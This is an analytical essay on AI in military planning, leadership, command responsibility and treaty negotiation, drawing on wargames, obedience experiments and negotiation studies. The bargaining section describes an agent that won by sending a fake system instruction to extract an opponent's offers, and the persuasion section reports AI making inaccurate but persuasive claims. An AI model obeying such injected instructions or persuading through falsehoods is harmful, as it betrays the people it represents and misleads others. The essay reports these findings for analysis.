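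A viable plan may still be the wrong one. Suppose one plan for the drifting ship sends every available fighter to protect it and leaves an airbase exposed for six hours, while another keeps half the fighters at the base and accepts a greater risk to the ship. Both could pass the Air Force's test. Choosing between them means weighing the risk to the ship's crew against the risk to the people at the base, and the 97% figure doesn't measure that. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, Shannon French and Lisa Lindsay (not the Lindsay of the two-by-two) argue that AI's most ethical and valuable role in military decisions is to generate options for people to choose between.

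### What happens to the staff

Software could quickly produce plans of ordinary quality before language models existed. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a test of CADET, a planning aid for the US Army. Judges graded plans from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical army quality, without knowing whether software or human staff had written them. The grades for CADET's plans and the staff's plans showed no statistically significant difference, and CADET was almost a hundred times faster. However, the grades varied so much that a real difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers also suspected that CADET would have scored better if its charts had shown less detail, so the judges were probably grading presentation as well as tactics.

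A test of this kind measures the quality of the plan but not its effect on the people who receive it. At the US Army War College in July 2025, a team in a wargame about the Pacific had access to Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team noticed half an hour into play, and even then one member deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

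Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an old model when they published it. Newer models should overlook resource limits less often. The team's behaviour is harder to fix with a better model, because the first plan proposed shapes how people think about all the others. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to work on a problem themselves before putting it to an AI.

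Asking a model for ten plans instead of one helps only if the plans differ in their assumptions. If the model wrongly assumes that a bridge can carry tanks, all ten plans may send tanks over it. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the same worry about a whole army. Mission command leaves each commander free to choose a method, but if commanders at every level consult the same AI, the army may centralise its decisions in an imperfect model without anyone ordering it to.

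Chinese researchers have put software in the supreme commander's place, though only in simulations. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that a team at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built an "AI commander" so that large computer wargames can run without a real one. The team gave it the experience and temperament of a human commander and limited its memory, so it discards some knowledge when the memory is full.

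The Air Force saw perfect recall as the machines' great advantage, but the Chinese team deliberately removed it from its AI commander. This was presumably because the AI has to stand in for a person, and perfect recall would make the wargame less realistic. The newspaper's account describes how the system works and what it is for, but is not evidence that the system commands better than a general. The researchers kept it in the laboratory.

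### Guessing what is over the hill

Goldfarb and Lindsay leave machines a large part in planning, which Hunter and Bowen (2023) think is too much. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that command decisions depend on abductive logic, which the inductive logic of machine learning cannot replace. In their view, more data and computing power will therefore not make AI very useful in tactical or strategic command.

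Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy's guns have fallen silent ten times before, and nine of those times the enemy was short of shells, then it is probably short of shells when they fall silent again. Abduction looks for the explanation that best accounts for the evidence, even if nothing like it has happened before. The Duke of Wellington described the business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill".

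An apocryphal story about the Vietnam War shows how induction can go wrong. Officials feed all their data on the war into a computer, ask when the United States will win, and go home for the weekend. On Monday they find a card that reads, "You won in 1965." *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells the story as a warning against reducing a complex world to general laws. A military bureaucracy can collect figures that all point to victory but don't measure whether the enemy is willing to go on fighting.

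Part of abduction is arithmetic. Suppose that the enemy's guns have stopped, civilians are leaving a village and somebody has repaired the road behind it. Before these reports, the staff thought a withdrawal 55% likely, a shortage of shells 40% likely and an attack 5% likely. It estimates that all three signs would appear in 5% of withdrawals, 2% of shortages and 80% of attacks. Multiplying the two percentages for each explanation and rescaling the results to total 100% gives a 53% chance of an attack, 36% of a withdrawal and 11% of a shortage.

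A staff that never thought of an attack would do the same calculation with only two explanations and conclude, with 77% confidence, that the enemy was withdrawing. Machines can do the calculation, but Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest for the step before it, when somebody has to think of an attack as a possible explanation.

Current language models can come up with explanations, at least in other fields. Given a faulty program it has never seen, a model can list possible causes, run a test to tell them apart and revise the list, which is inference to the best explanation by any practical definition. Hunter and Bowen infer what a system can do from how it learned, but that conclusion doesn't follow. A model trained by fitting it to past data isn't necessarily limited to repeating past patterns, just as a general who learned from experience can still have a new idea. The journal received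 their article in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and they had narrower systems in mind.

Debugging is still much easier than command in one respect, because a programmer can test an explanation of a bug in a few seconds by running the program again. A commander can send a scout, but the scout may not come back, and the enemy may have arranged what the scout sees. Success with software is therefore only moderate evidence that a model would guess well in war.

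Another War College exercise, in July 2025, was a more direct test but not a good one. Army strategists in training had to propose American responses to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. Nothing in the scenario pointed to Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from the omission that the AI could not reason abductively. But Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in writing about conflict between China and the United States, so a model would not need an unprecedented leap to mention it. The students also missed it, though they could reason abductively. The exercise shows that an old model failed to mention something obvious, which is a weakness in a planning aid but not evidence that it cannot reason abductively.

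Hunter and Bowen find better support in games. They cite a 2023 Go match in which a human amateur beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games. The program had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, each with exact rules and a clear winner. It nevertheless failed to detect that the amateur was slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones, which a decent human player would have seen coming. A machine can evidently be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can find. The amateur had learned the method from another program, which researchers had built to search for such weaknesses, so the match is also a warning to human commanders whose opponents have such software.

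Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as the biggest obstacle. A class of problems is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can answer every case correctly. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains problems of this kind, so war presumably does too. But people play Magic well without solving undecidable problems, and a machine could do the same. A general or a computer needs a good guess in time to act, not a procedure that is always right, and the proof doesn't show that the general's guess will be better.

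### Can a machine learn judgement?

Lindsay (2023) calls judgement "a consummately human task", but in one sense software can learn it. A commander who fires at aircraft that are 92% likely to be hostile, but holds fire at 88%, treats shooting down a friendly aircraft as between 7 and 12 times as bad as letting a hostile one through. Given enough of the commander's past decisions, software can estimate that ratio and use it to predict whether the commander would fire at the next aircraft.

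AI companies use a similar method to train language models on people's preferences. In planning, officers would compare many pairs of plans and say which plan they prefer in each pair. Software would then give each plan a score, s, chosen so that the probability of preferring plan A to plan B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A scores two points more than B, officers should choose A about 88% of the time. A second model would learn to predict the scores of new plans. Officers can make thousands of these comparisons in peacetime, and they would largely agree on many tactical questions, so a machine could probably learn much of their tactical judgement this way. Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for judgement that people can state in advance would then be wider than it first appears, because officers could express their judgement by choosing between plans instead of putting it into words.

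The software learns which plans officers approve of. To learn which plans win wars, it would need data on the outcomes of real wars, and there haven't been enough of them. Suppose a strategist wins 60% of evenly matched wars on average. To distinguish that strategist from a coin toss by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher would need the results of nearly 200 comparable wars. Simulated wars are easy to produce, but they contain their designers' assumptions about what the enemy will do and when it will give up.

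An essay in War on the Rocks argues that AI should shape American command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, even though people will often be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations. Go players learned to respect a program's baffling moves because it kept winning. But a government can't rerun a war to test a baffling strategy, and the AI that recommended it would have too short a record to justify much trust.

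Human generals have the same problem, since none has fought 200 wars either. The historian Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions from the Korean War to the present and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, found no meaningful pattern in them. They take this as a reason not to rely on machines that look for patterns, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that experienced commanders have learned one. In September 2026 an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, called the American military's model of human decision-making in AI-enabled war unrealistic and described any advantages people may have as modest. If that is right, the claim that people should make strategic decisions because they make them better is hard to support with evidence.

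Disagreement about goals creates a different difficulty, which more data would not remove. Language models can produce goals, as they do when researchers have them play national leaders in crisis games. But suppose a model has to learn its war aims from a cabinet of three ministers, who are choosing between an immediate ceasefire, recovering the lost territory and overthrowing the enemy government. The first minister prefers them in that order. The second ranks recovering the territory first, overthrowing the government second and a ceasefire last. The third ranks overthrowing the government first, a ceasefire second and recovering the territory last.

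Even with perfect information about each minister's preferences, a model may have no cabinet preference to learn. In a cabinet of three, two ministers could prefer a ceasefire to recovering the territory, two could prefer recovering the territory to overthrowing the government, and two could prefer overthrowing the government to a ceasefire. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because a ceasefire would have to score higher than itself. The model could pick an aim by some rule, such as giving the first minister's vote more weight, but somebody would have to choose the rule, and the ministers would have as much reason to argue about that as about the war.

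## Could a machine lead soldiers?

Once a government has settled its aims and a staff has written a workable plan, somebody still has to get soldiers to carry it out while they are tired, frightened and under fire. Australian doctrine calls this leading and lists it separately from making decisions. When a lieutenant decides that the platoon should cross a field at dusk, planning software might have made a better decision, but it is harder to give a machine the job of getting thirty people to stand up and start walking.

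### What leaders have that machines may lack

People usually say soldiers follow a leader because of some mixture of trust, personal example, shared risk, moral authority, care for subordinates and the leader's own liability to punishment. Machines lack most of these today. Some of the gaps come from how engineers build the machines or from laws that a parliament could change, and only a few seem inherent to machines.

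Trust between a leader and soldiers must be mutual. Soldiers can come to rely on a machine that keeps being right, as they rely on a compass. But a good leader also trusts subordinates and gives more freedom to those who have earned it, and Hepworth and colleagues hold that a machine cannot return trust in this way. Software could be designed to grant that freedom by logging how often each squad's reports prove accurate and supervising the reliable squads less. However, trusting someone normally also involves accepting a risk, and the software would have nothing to lose if a squad proved unreliable.

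Soldiers may also mistake a machine's behaviour for loyalty. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software favours familiar data. The platoon could easily take this for affection and start treating the vehicle like a military dog.

Leading by example and sharing risk are harder to build into a machine. Soldiers will be glad to have an armed robot go through a door first, but they won't think it brave, because the army can load the same software into another robot. A lieutenant who goes first shows the platoon that someone who knows the plan is willing to risk their life on it. A machine can't show this as long as copies of it survive. However, a general fifty kilometres behind the front doesn't show it either, and soldiers still obey generals. Shared risk therefore seems to matter most for the junior leaders whom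 soldiers can see.

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) separates two worries about care. One is that a machine would waste lives, for example by using infantry to clear the way for a more valuable robot. This worry is about performance, so good casualty figures would eventually resolve it. The other is that a machine should not decide who risks death, however well it does so. Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that kind of respect. Republican political philosophers add that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power, and a machine's power seems arbitrary if the machine can't give and weigh reasons with others. Current language models do exchange reasons in some sense, so the republican argument now depends on whether that exchange counts as giving and weighing reasons.

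Sparrow and Henschke, both philosophers, think these objections have merit but find it difficult to state them in a way that doesn't also apply to human commanders. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and generals sometimes sacrifice soldiers' lives in ways they could never justify to those who die. The point about consent is weaker for conscripts, who did not choose to enlist.

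Sparrow gives concrete examples of the problem of moral authority in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Henschke. He says computers will not be "wracked by regret", will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving family why their son came home in a body bag. The family would presumably want to hear from somebody who made the decision and has to live with it, even though a language model could write them a decent letter. Nobody knows whether a future machine could feel regret, so this gap may or may not be permanent. Sparrow also thinks that people in an occupied town would react badly to a soldier at a checkpoint who explained, "A computer told me to be here."

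Formal authority is the easiest part of leadership to give a machine. A parliament could give a program the rank of captain and make disobeying it an offence. Finding out whether soldiers would follow the program requires experiments.

### Do people obey machines?

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many ordinary people would give what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger when an experimenter told them to. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's place in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. According to Reporterzy.info's *Milgram experiment 2023*, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons on the shock machine, whether a robot or a human gave the instructions. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them* reports that two people in each group withdrew, and that both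 in the robot group did so at the eighth button.

If two people were 10% of a group, each group had about 20 members. In a group that small, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The experiment shows that most people don't dismiss a robot's orders, but it can't show that they obey robots as readily as they obey people. Participants may also have been obeying the psychologists who had put the robot there.

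A later experiment, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), did find a difference. It gave people the dull job of changing the extensions of computer files and randomly assigned each person a human supervisor or Pepper, a humanoid robot, which urged them on if they paused for more than ten seconds. The human was obeyed by 75% of participants and the robot by 63%. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that people under the human changed 355 files on average, at 23 seconds per file, while people under the robot changed 224, or 37% fewer, at 82 seconds per file. These averages seem inconsistent, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take five hours, against a little over two hours for the human group. A few very slow participants probably inflated the 82-second average, so the file count is the more reliable measure.

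The gap in effort was larger than the gap in obedience. An army would have reason to worry about this, because soldiers can obey an order to advance and still advance slowly. But renaming files is very different from combat. Participants had no comrades to protect, no training in obedience and no punishment to fear, and Pepper had no record of being right about things that mattered to them.

Research on soldiers has mostly measured attitudes. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and Sparrow surveyed American officer cadets to test the common assumption that young people entering the armed forces will readily trust AI (*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, 2024). Hepworth and colleagues report that cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed robots than in one directed by a machine. Lushenko said on the podcast that training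 could bring cadets to trust and support machine-directed teams. He may be right, but the cadets' survey answers are weak evidence of how they would act after training or in combat.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment that Lushenko ran with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. A conjoint experiment varies many features of a scenario at random to find out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war, which differed in nine respects, such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

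| Change in the description | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |

Civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much as autonomy. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but officers still gave fully autonomous systems an average of 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint.

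Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition suits a tool, but it doesn't cover what a private needs to feel about a sergeant, and no scenario asked the officers to take an order from a machine. Officers may also endorse systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem.

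### Centaurs and minotaurs

Much of this research takes its terms from a dispute about whether people will direct machines or the reverse. The defence analyst Paul Scharre called mixed teams of people and machines centaurs, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The human supplies judgement, and the machine supplies speed, strength and sensors. Sparrow and Henschke reply that many teams will be minotaurs, with a bull's head on a human body, in which the machine chooses the targets and sets the goals while people do the physical work.

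The argument rests on an old surprise in computer science. Perception, walking and handling objects, which children and animals do without thinking, turned out to be harder for machines than chess and mathematics, which researchers in the 1950s had expected to be the difficult part. If "AI heads" are ahead of "robot bodies", as Sparrow and Henschke put it, armies can replace the people who give directions sooner than the people who load shells, fix engines and climb stairs.

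Their main civilian example is an Amazon warehouse. Software decides where to store goods so as to save time later, and no worker could find anything without it. A handheld device tells each worker what to fetch and from where. For a military version, they describe infantry whose headsets mark threats and suggest goals. A soldier who knows that the software has more information, and that ignoring it endangers the squad, will come to treat its advice as an order.

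The warehouse also shows that a machine can direct people without leading them. The device decides who fetches what, but people turn up because the company pays them, and they would probably leave if it stopped. Similarly, a gun crew may get its targets from software, but if it keeps loading under shellfire, the likely reasons are the sergeant, the crew's friendships and military law. Sparrow and Henschke make a good case that machines will take over much of the directing, but in their examples people still do the leading.

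Scharre, who debated Sparrow on the US Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023), had argued for centaurs. According to Sparrow and Henschke, Scharre grants that fully autonomous weapons will have some uses but expects mixed teams to win in most cases, because AI struggles with unfamiliar situations and moral dilemmas. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It could fire by itself, but a person authorises each engagement to avoid hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this person hardly ever contradicts the machine, which would make C-RAM a minotaur already. A count of how often C-RAM operators refuse to fire would help to test this.

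Ukraine's ground robots mostly fit Scharre's picture better, because people steer nearly all of them. In 2023 Sparrow and Henschke listed moving ordnance among the jobs that required humans, yet by November 2026 Ukrainian robots were making more than a thousand supply and evacuation runs a day. Remote control explains most of the discrepancy, because a robot that can't find its own way through mud and wreckage can still carry ammunition if somebody steers it. Sparrow and Henschke were right that people are still needed to load and repair the machines, and to clear buildings, which ground robots can't yet do as infantry can.

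Minotaurs are easier to find in targeting. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine had taken significant steps towards letting a computer allocate targets to its weapons, which people still had to move and load. They concede that the label depends on who counts as part of the team. A squad that takes its goals from software is a minotaur, but if the team includes the human colonel who set the software's task, it looks like a centaur.

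### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander can go to prison for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes or report them for prosecution.

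Suppose that software directs a company of soldiers, and its drones show one squad shooting prisoners. The software keeps sending the squad forward because the squad is gaining ground. A human captain who did this would meet all three conditions. The International Criminal Court can't try the software, because the Rome Statute gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons. States could amend the treaty to allow a trial, but that would not solve the problem of punishment, because it is unclear what a sentence would be. Prison punishes people by taking away years they wanted to spend elsewhere. Engineers can already retrain or delete a program without a trial, and nobody has shown that a program fears either.

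There is also a gap in responsibility when a human commands a machine. If a robot fires on an ambulance because its software misclassified the vehicle, the robot has committed no crime, since war crimes generally require intent. The commander is therefore responsible only for their own conduct in deploying the robot, not for a subordinate's crime. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, argue that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant system that they can't control or at least turn off. They want states to build in ways for a human to retake control and override the machine.

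The obvious solution is to have an officer sign the machine's orders. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to settle on something like this, with responsibility assigned to a human further up the chain. Armed forces already hold people accountable without much regard to personal fault. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep. But a criminal court must find fault in the person it punishes, and a signature doesn't establish fault. An officer who signs 200 orders in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If the officer had no time to understand an order, or no real freedom to refuse it, signing it only gives the grieving parents the name of someone to hold responsible. This is close to what Pigeau and McCann call ineffectual command, in which a person has responsibility without the power to match.

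Requiring officers to sign for a system's orders can still do some good, because those who know that their careers depend on the orders have a reason to demand better testing, or fewer orders per shift, before they agree to use the system.

Jensen and Sharp also want to punish people who override a machine without justification and make things worse. They would excuse an override that was reasonable at the time, and they warn that people already defer to machines too much. But the rule could increase that deference, because an officer can blame the software for a bad order he followed but not for a good one he overrode.

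### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would close the gap by treating the machine as a subordinate under mission command, where the commander states an intent and limits and leaves the machine to work out the method. They take the phrase "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed instead that commanders write down in advance what an autonomous system may do in various situations, much as patients write directives about their future care.

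They revisit Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army to find out how much of mission command a machine could manage.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
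| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The changes in the last column are based largely on a fictional example. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy missiles rule out a helicopter. The commander decides to use a robot vehicle, which offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, one is partly hidden under trees, and one is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the second, tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

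On the way, the robot slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2–3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only way round adds 7%. The robot asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, reasoning that the commander wanted above all to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when the message finally arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

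The story clearly illustrates what disciplined initiative might look like in a machine, and a robot that waited beside the tree for a reply would have been worse. But the story's good ending is invented. If the soldier had died on the detour, an inquiry would have had to determine whether the robot showed initiative or exceeded its orders. A human driver could be questioned about what they knew and intended, and disciplined if the answer was bad. With the robot, investigators would have to examine logs and question engineers who were nowhere near the battle.

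The "yes" for risk acceptance is also doubtful. The robot calculates the risks of each route, which machines do well, but the commander accepts those risks and the unconscious soldier, who can't be consulted, bears them. Shared understanding has a different problem. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far measured only how well people understand the machine. Nobody has yet properly defined the machine's understanding of the people.

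Hepworth and colleagues argue that the chain of human decisions behind an autonomous system keeps responsibility from disappearing. They would place responsibility with the military unit as a whole and rely on existing regulations and doctrine. An investigator could use the chain to identify whom to question, but being part of it doesn't mean a person did something wrong. If the designer, the tester and the commander each acted reasonably, the unit may be accountable even though no individual is.

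In the example, the machine only takes orders from a person. The other soldiers watch uneasily as it drives away with their friend, though they know carrying the casualty themselves would have put more people in danger. Their commander has assured them that this was the casualty's best chance, and will have to face them if it wasn't.

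## Can machines negotiate and make treaties?

Soldiers trust a commander's promise partly because they can see who made it. A treaty needs more support, because it is a promise between governments that may have fought each other for years. Officials prepare a position, bargain and draft a text. Somebody with authority then commits the state, a legislature often has to approve, and each side checks that the other is complying. Machines already do a useful share of the preparation and drafting, and they bargain well in some experiments. They cannot commit a state, partly because the law does not allow it and partly for reasons that changing the law would not remove.

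### Preparing and drafting

So far, diplomats use language models mainly for reading and writing. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund reports that the State Department's chatbot has reached 62,000 employees, who say it saves them an average of two hours a week. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft recommendations in an afternoon instead of several days.

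Other tools help diplomats rehearse. ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a chatbot still in testing, suggests strategies and likely responses. It draws on published State Department records and the oral histories that ADST, an American association, collects from diplomats. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) announced a course for conflict mediators. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) predicts that AI will remain a tool for diplomats, at least in the short term.

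Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told reporters in November 2026 that AI helps people prepare for international talks. According to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said that one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully. He added that people must always check the answers. It is unclear from these remarks whether a model has shaped the terms of any actual agreement.

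The most detailed public trial of using machines to draft peace agreements concerns Ukraine. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave language models the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. Software found relevant passages and a model based its answers on them, which makes it less likely to invent facts. The researchers asked what past agreements had in common, then what divided Russia and Ukraine and who might sabotage a deal. Finally, they asked for three draft agreements of increasing ambition.

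The drafts covered the right subjects but contained some strange terms. Even the least ambitious draft had Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, apparently in return for little more than a ceasefire, though this is about the largest concession Russia could make. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine. Perhaps the model picked this up from civil wars, after which former enemies sometimes join one army. When the researchers asked for terms closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact, but its new draft had Ukraine remain non-aligned while keeping the option of joining NATO.

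Diplomats sometimes leave a contradiction in a text on purpose to postpone a quarrel, but they know which quarrel they are postponing. This contradiction looks accidental, and a newer model would probably catch it. A better model would help less with the defence pact, because whether that term is absurd depends on what each government wants, which the researchers had to supply themselves.

The same think tank has built an interactive program that looks for overlap between the two sides' positions. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that researchers trained it on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's demands. In the same piece, Mark Freeman, who directs an institute in Spain that works on peace transitions, argues that negotiators often have very little time before a conflict hardens, and that AI could speed up limited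 early deals. This would help where drafting causes the delay. In Ukraine, the models' output listed territory and security guarantees as the main obstacles, which both governments already knew. Small delegations probably have more to gain, since a country that sends five people to a large conference can't otherwise read every draft.

### Bargaining

In November 2022, Meta published Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and they need allies to make progress. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to the other players that fit those moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

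The board game Diplomacy resembles statecraft in that players need alliances with rivals they can't trust. But Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that private agreements in the game do not bind anyone's later moves. Meta trained Cicero to describe the moves it was actually planning, but it planned afresh each turn, so an accurate account of its plans in spring could be useless by autumn. A government that relied on a similar promise could lose territory rather than a game.

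The largest test of bargaining between language models appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes the test, an international competition with entrants from over 40 countries and more than 180,000 negotiations. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which negotiated against one another in a round robin. An earlier version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), used three scenarios in the final round: the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The chair has only a price, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A tenancy has several terms, so both sides can gain if, for example, a tenant in a hurry pays more rent to move in earlier. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

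The researchers compared agents by warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and by dominance, meaning assertiveness. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the tenancy and job talks they earned more points overall. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. If failure scores nothing, a hypothetical dominant agent that earns 60 points per deal but closes only half of its negotiations would average 30 points. A warm agent that earns 50 points per deal and closes nine in ten would average 45.

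One entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. The entrant behind "Therapist 2.0" told that agent to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and profiting from them.

When a government breaks off peace talks, it goes on fighting, so the side better able to bear this risks less by being ruthless. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research on human negotiators in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. The advantage of warmth may therefore be weakest when one side is losing the war. Vaccaro and Curhan also describe the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person.

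Another strong entrant, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that works only on machines. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction, telling the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and assuring it that the answer would stay hidden. Newer models may resist this trick, but a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than a contestant to find others. A ministry that gave an AI negotiator its real bottom line would have to protect it as carefully as its codes.

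Studies that compare models with people find a fairly consistent difference in negotiating style. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 of these studies and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro play the same games in groups of their own. For most chips, players knew the value to themselves but not to the others.

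Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the seller and 90 cents to the buyer, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the seller gives five blue chips for three green ones, the seller gains 50 cents and the buyer gains $3. If the seller asked for eight green chips instead, the seller would gain $3 and the buyer 50 cents, but a buyer who valued blue chips a little less would refuse.

The models favoured conservative offers that left a lot for the other side, and other models usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. The totals were still close. In the version with three kinds of chip, people captured 59% of the possible gains and the better model captured 62%. A statistical program written for the game captured up to 80% by making aggressive offers that were often refused.

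Similar totals can hide a large difference in who gets what. A model that conceded this readily to a tougher opponent might reach a deal every time, but on bad terms. This experiment can't show whether it would, because people and models never played each other and both models date from 2024. The ruthless agent in the MIT competition also suggests that the conservative style is only a default that a paragraph of instructions can change.

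A machine may be more useful mediating between the parties than working for one side. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. Once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Pairs adopted 87% of the proposals, which rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people's own agreements almost never contained. The timing matters because a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while haggling, when the seller could hold out for more, but can safely admit it once the price is settled.

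A ceasefire doesn't settle the bargain in this way, since either side can reopen it by attacking. A government that told the machine it had two weeks of shells left would be taking a serious risk even after signing. The method looks more promising for trade or fishing agreements, if the two governments can agree on who runs the machine.

### Persuasion

Negotiators also try to change minds, and AI models have done so better than human experts in text chats. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several groups of people argue for British policy positions, and measured how far each moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

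| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

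Conditions for this kind of persuasion are worse in a negotiation. The people in the experiment were paid volunteers who had no advisers and nothing to lose by changing their minds. An ambassador has staff who can check 37 claims overnight, and may privately agree with all of them but lack permission to concede anything. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

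### Committing the state

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out who can act for a state. Envoys normally produce "full powers", a document in which their government names them as the people who may negotiate, adopt or sign a treaty. States can agree to do without the document. Because of their office, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need it. Ambassadors and conference delegates can adopt certain texts without it, but that alone doesn't let them bind their state.

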